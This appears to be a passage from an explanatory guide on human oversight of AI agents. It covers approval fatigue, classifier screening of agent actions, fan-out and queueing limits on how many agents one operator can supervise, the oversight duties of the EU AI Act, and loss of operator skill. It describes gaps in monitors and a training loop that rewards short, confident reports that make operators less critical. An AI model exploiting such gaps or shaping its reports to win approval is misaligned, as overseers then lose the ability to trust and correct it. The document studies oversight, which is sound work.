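Approval fatigue happens when people get so many requests that they stop examining what they approve. Resilient Cyber's *The Human in the Loop Illusion* reports that users approve 93% of Claude Code's permission requests. That is consistent with fatigue, but it would also be the right rate if 93% of the requests were harmless. Better evidence of fatigue would be users approving faster as a session goes on, or approving requests that a fresh reader would refuse.

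Companies have responded by letting software screen the actions. Cursor, which makes a coding tool, says its classifier blocks about 4% of the actions it reviews. The agent first receives an explanation and can try a safer method, so only about 7% of conversations lead to an interruption. These figures don't measure how many harmful actions the classifier lets through. Simon Willison, a software developer, thinks Anthropic's automatic mode is better than asking people to approve actions constantly, but notes that it would still have failed to stop the action in 11% of the cases he discusses.

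OpenAI reported in September 2026 that over half of its researchers' successful tasks estimated to take a human four to eight hours had involved at least one human intervention. OpenAI used an AI classifier to judge the outcomes and excluded uncertain ones. Some people may have intervened because they changed their minds, but OpenAI concludes that agents need significant human steering, especially on complex tasks. An operator should therefore plan to correct a long run at some point.

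### How many agents one person can supervise

Olsen and Goodrich, in *Metrics for Evaluating Human-Robot Interactions*, give a formula for the number of robots that one person can direct. Neglect tolerance (NT) is the time a robot can go without attention before its performance drops below an acceptable minimum. Interaction effort (IE) is, roughly, the time the person spends on it at each visit. The number of robots, which they call fan-out, is

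fan-out = NT/IE + 1

If an agent can work alone for 50 minutes and each check takes 10 minutes, the operator can supervise 50/10 + 1 = 6 agents. The operator checks them in rotation and returns to each one just as its 50 minutes run out. The "+ 1" is the agent under review while the other five work.

Olsen and Goodrich point out several complications. A robot can move quickly towards its target and still be heading into a dead end, so a person judging by its apparent progress may overestimate how long it can safely go unattended. People who distrust a robot return to it sooner. Each additional robot makes every visit longer, because the person has more to remember. Robots in a crowded space get in each other's way, much as agents might if they edited the same files.

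The rotation also leaves no slack. Suppose each agent needs attention at random, still after 50 minutes on average, and checks vary around an average of ten minutes. An agent that needs attention does nothing useful until the operator has dealt with it. If both times follow an exponential distribution, a standard queueing calculation gives these results:

| Agents | Share of time the operator is busy | Average wait before a check begins |
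|---|---|---|
| 3 | 47% | 4 minutes |
| 4 | 60% | 6 minutes |
| 5 | 72% | 10 minutes |
| 6 | 81% | 14 minutes |

Cummings and Mitchell cite studies in which operators did significantly worse once they were busy more than 70% of the time. By that standard, the limit in this example drops from six agents to four.

Alerts that arrive together are worse. Six agents might all lose access to the same database, or all have questions waiting when the operator arrives in the morning. The last agent then waits 50 minutes, and the average wait is 25. Cummings and Mitchell add the wait, WT, to the formula:

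fan-out = NT/(IE + WT) + 1

With a 25-minute wait, this gives 50/35 + 1, or about 2.4 agents. An operator who answers alerts in order of arrival could also reach the most urgent one too late, so each alert should show its deadline.

The waiting time includes time when a machine needs attention and the operator hasn't noticed. In the experiment, 12 people each supervised four simulated drones with one of four levels of automation. Accounting for waits lowered the estimated capacity by 36% to 67%, with a 36% reduction even when the drones fired unless vetoed. Unnoticed problems made up 63% of the waiting time in the easier sessions and 72% in the harder ones. With only three people at each level of automation, these percentages are imprecise. When the software recommended changes to the schedule, people became absorbed in perfecting it and neglected the drones. A queue of suggestions could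 easily distract an agent's operator in the same way.

By mid-August 2026, OpenAI's research organisation was running an average of 3.1 eight-hour days of agent work for every human working day. This figure doesn't show how many agents a researcher can supervise well.

### What European law requires

The European Union's AI Act will require the makers of high-risk systems to provide some of these responses. High-risk uses include screening job applicants, so a program that sorts applications would probably be covered and the record migration probably would not. Under the European Commission's *Article 14*, the people assigned to oversee a high-risk system must be able to understand its abilities and limits, monitor it for anomalies, interpret its output, and stay aware of automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on what a machine produces.

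Under the remaining points, in the copy published by activeMind.legal, the overseer must be able to decide against using the system and to disregard, override or reverse its output. They must also be able to halt it in a safe state with a "stop" button or a similar procedure. All of this applies "as appropriate and proportionate".

These duties were due to start on 2 August 2026, but the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), published nine days earlier, postponed them. Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026) gives the new date as 2 December 2027 for the high-risk uses listed in the Act's Annex III, which include hiring. For AI in products that already have their own safety rules, the date is 2 August 2028.

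These points do not set an interval between reviews or require approval of each action, so they leave room for supervision at checkpoints. But a system that its overseer could stop only at the daily report would probably not meet the stop requirement. Anthropic argues that regulators should ask whether people can monitor agents and intervene effectively, and should not require approval of every action, because that would add friction without necessarily adding safety. The company sells agents and would benefit from lighter rules, but the evidence on approvals supports its argument against requiring them for every action.

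### Whether supervising agents makes people worse at it

A stop button is of little use to an operator who no longer recognises when to press it. In *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, Margaret Mitchell, Avijit Ghosh and Samir Passi argue that "oversight degrades the overseer". Unused skills fade, as Bainbridge argued, and approval fatigue makes operators less attentive, so operators of more capable agents are less prepared for rare but important failures.

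They also describe a feedback loop relevant to state summaries. Developers may use people's approvals to train agents. If a tired operator approves a report because it is short and confident, training favours short, confident reports, which make the next operator less critical. This can happen without any developer intending it, whenever approval counts as success whether or not anybody examined the work.

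In Anthropic's data, experienced users interrupt agents almost twice as often as beginners, which is the best evidence against the claim that using agents simply makes people passive. People may be learning where their attention is useful, as they did with earlier tools. Mitchell and colleagues answer that agents act instead of returning results for a person to judge, as a search engine does, and that agents are improving too quickly for people to adapt.

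There is no decisive evidence on whether operators get better or worse at supervising agents as they gain experience. Experienced users' more frequent interruptions do not prove better judgement, and people who found agents frustrating may have quit before they became experienced. Much of the evidence for declining skill comes from other kinds of automation, essay writing with chatbots, and self-reports. A proper test would follow operators for months and compare how many planted errors they caught at the start and at the end.

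The criticism seems strongest against constant requests for approval. Mitchell and colleagues propose, among other remedies, that the agent finish a logical unit of work and present all the changes together, which is close to a checkpoint. But loss of skill is at least as much of a problem with checkpoints, because an operator who reads one page a day does even less of the work than one who approves each step. They therefore recommend that people regularly do some of the work without AI. They also recommend that the person who reviews a result should not gain from approving it.

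They also propose planting known errors in the agent's output to see whether the operator finds them. If an operator catches 12 of 20, each review finds about 60% of problems, and the best review interval in the earlier example falls from 2.6 hours to 1.7. The harness has to remove the planted errors before anybody acts on them. Mitchell and colleagues warn that employers could use the scores to judge staff, which would give operators a reason to hunt for planted errors and neglect the real ones.
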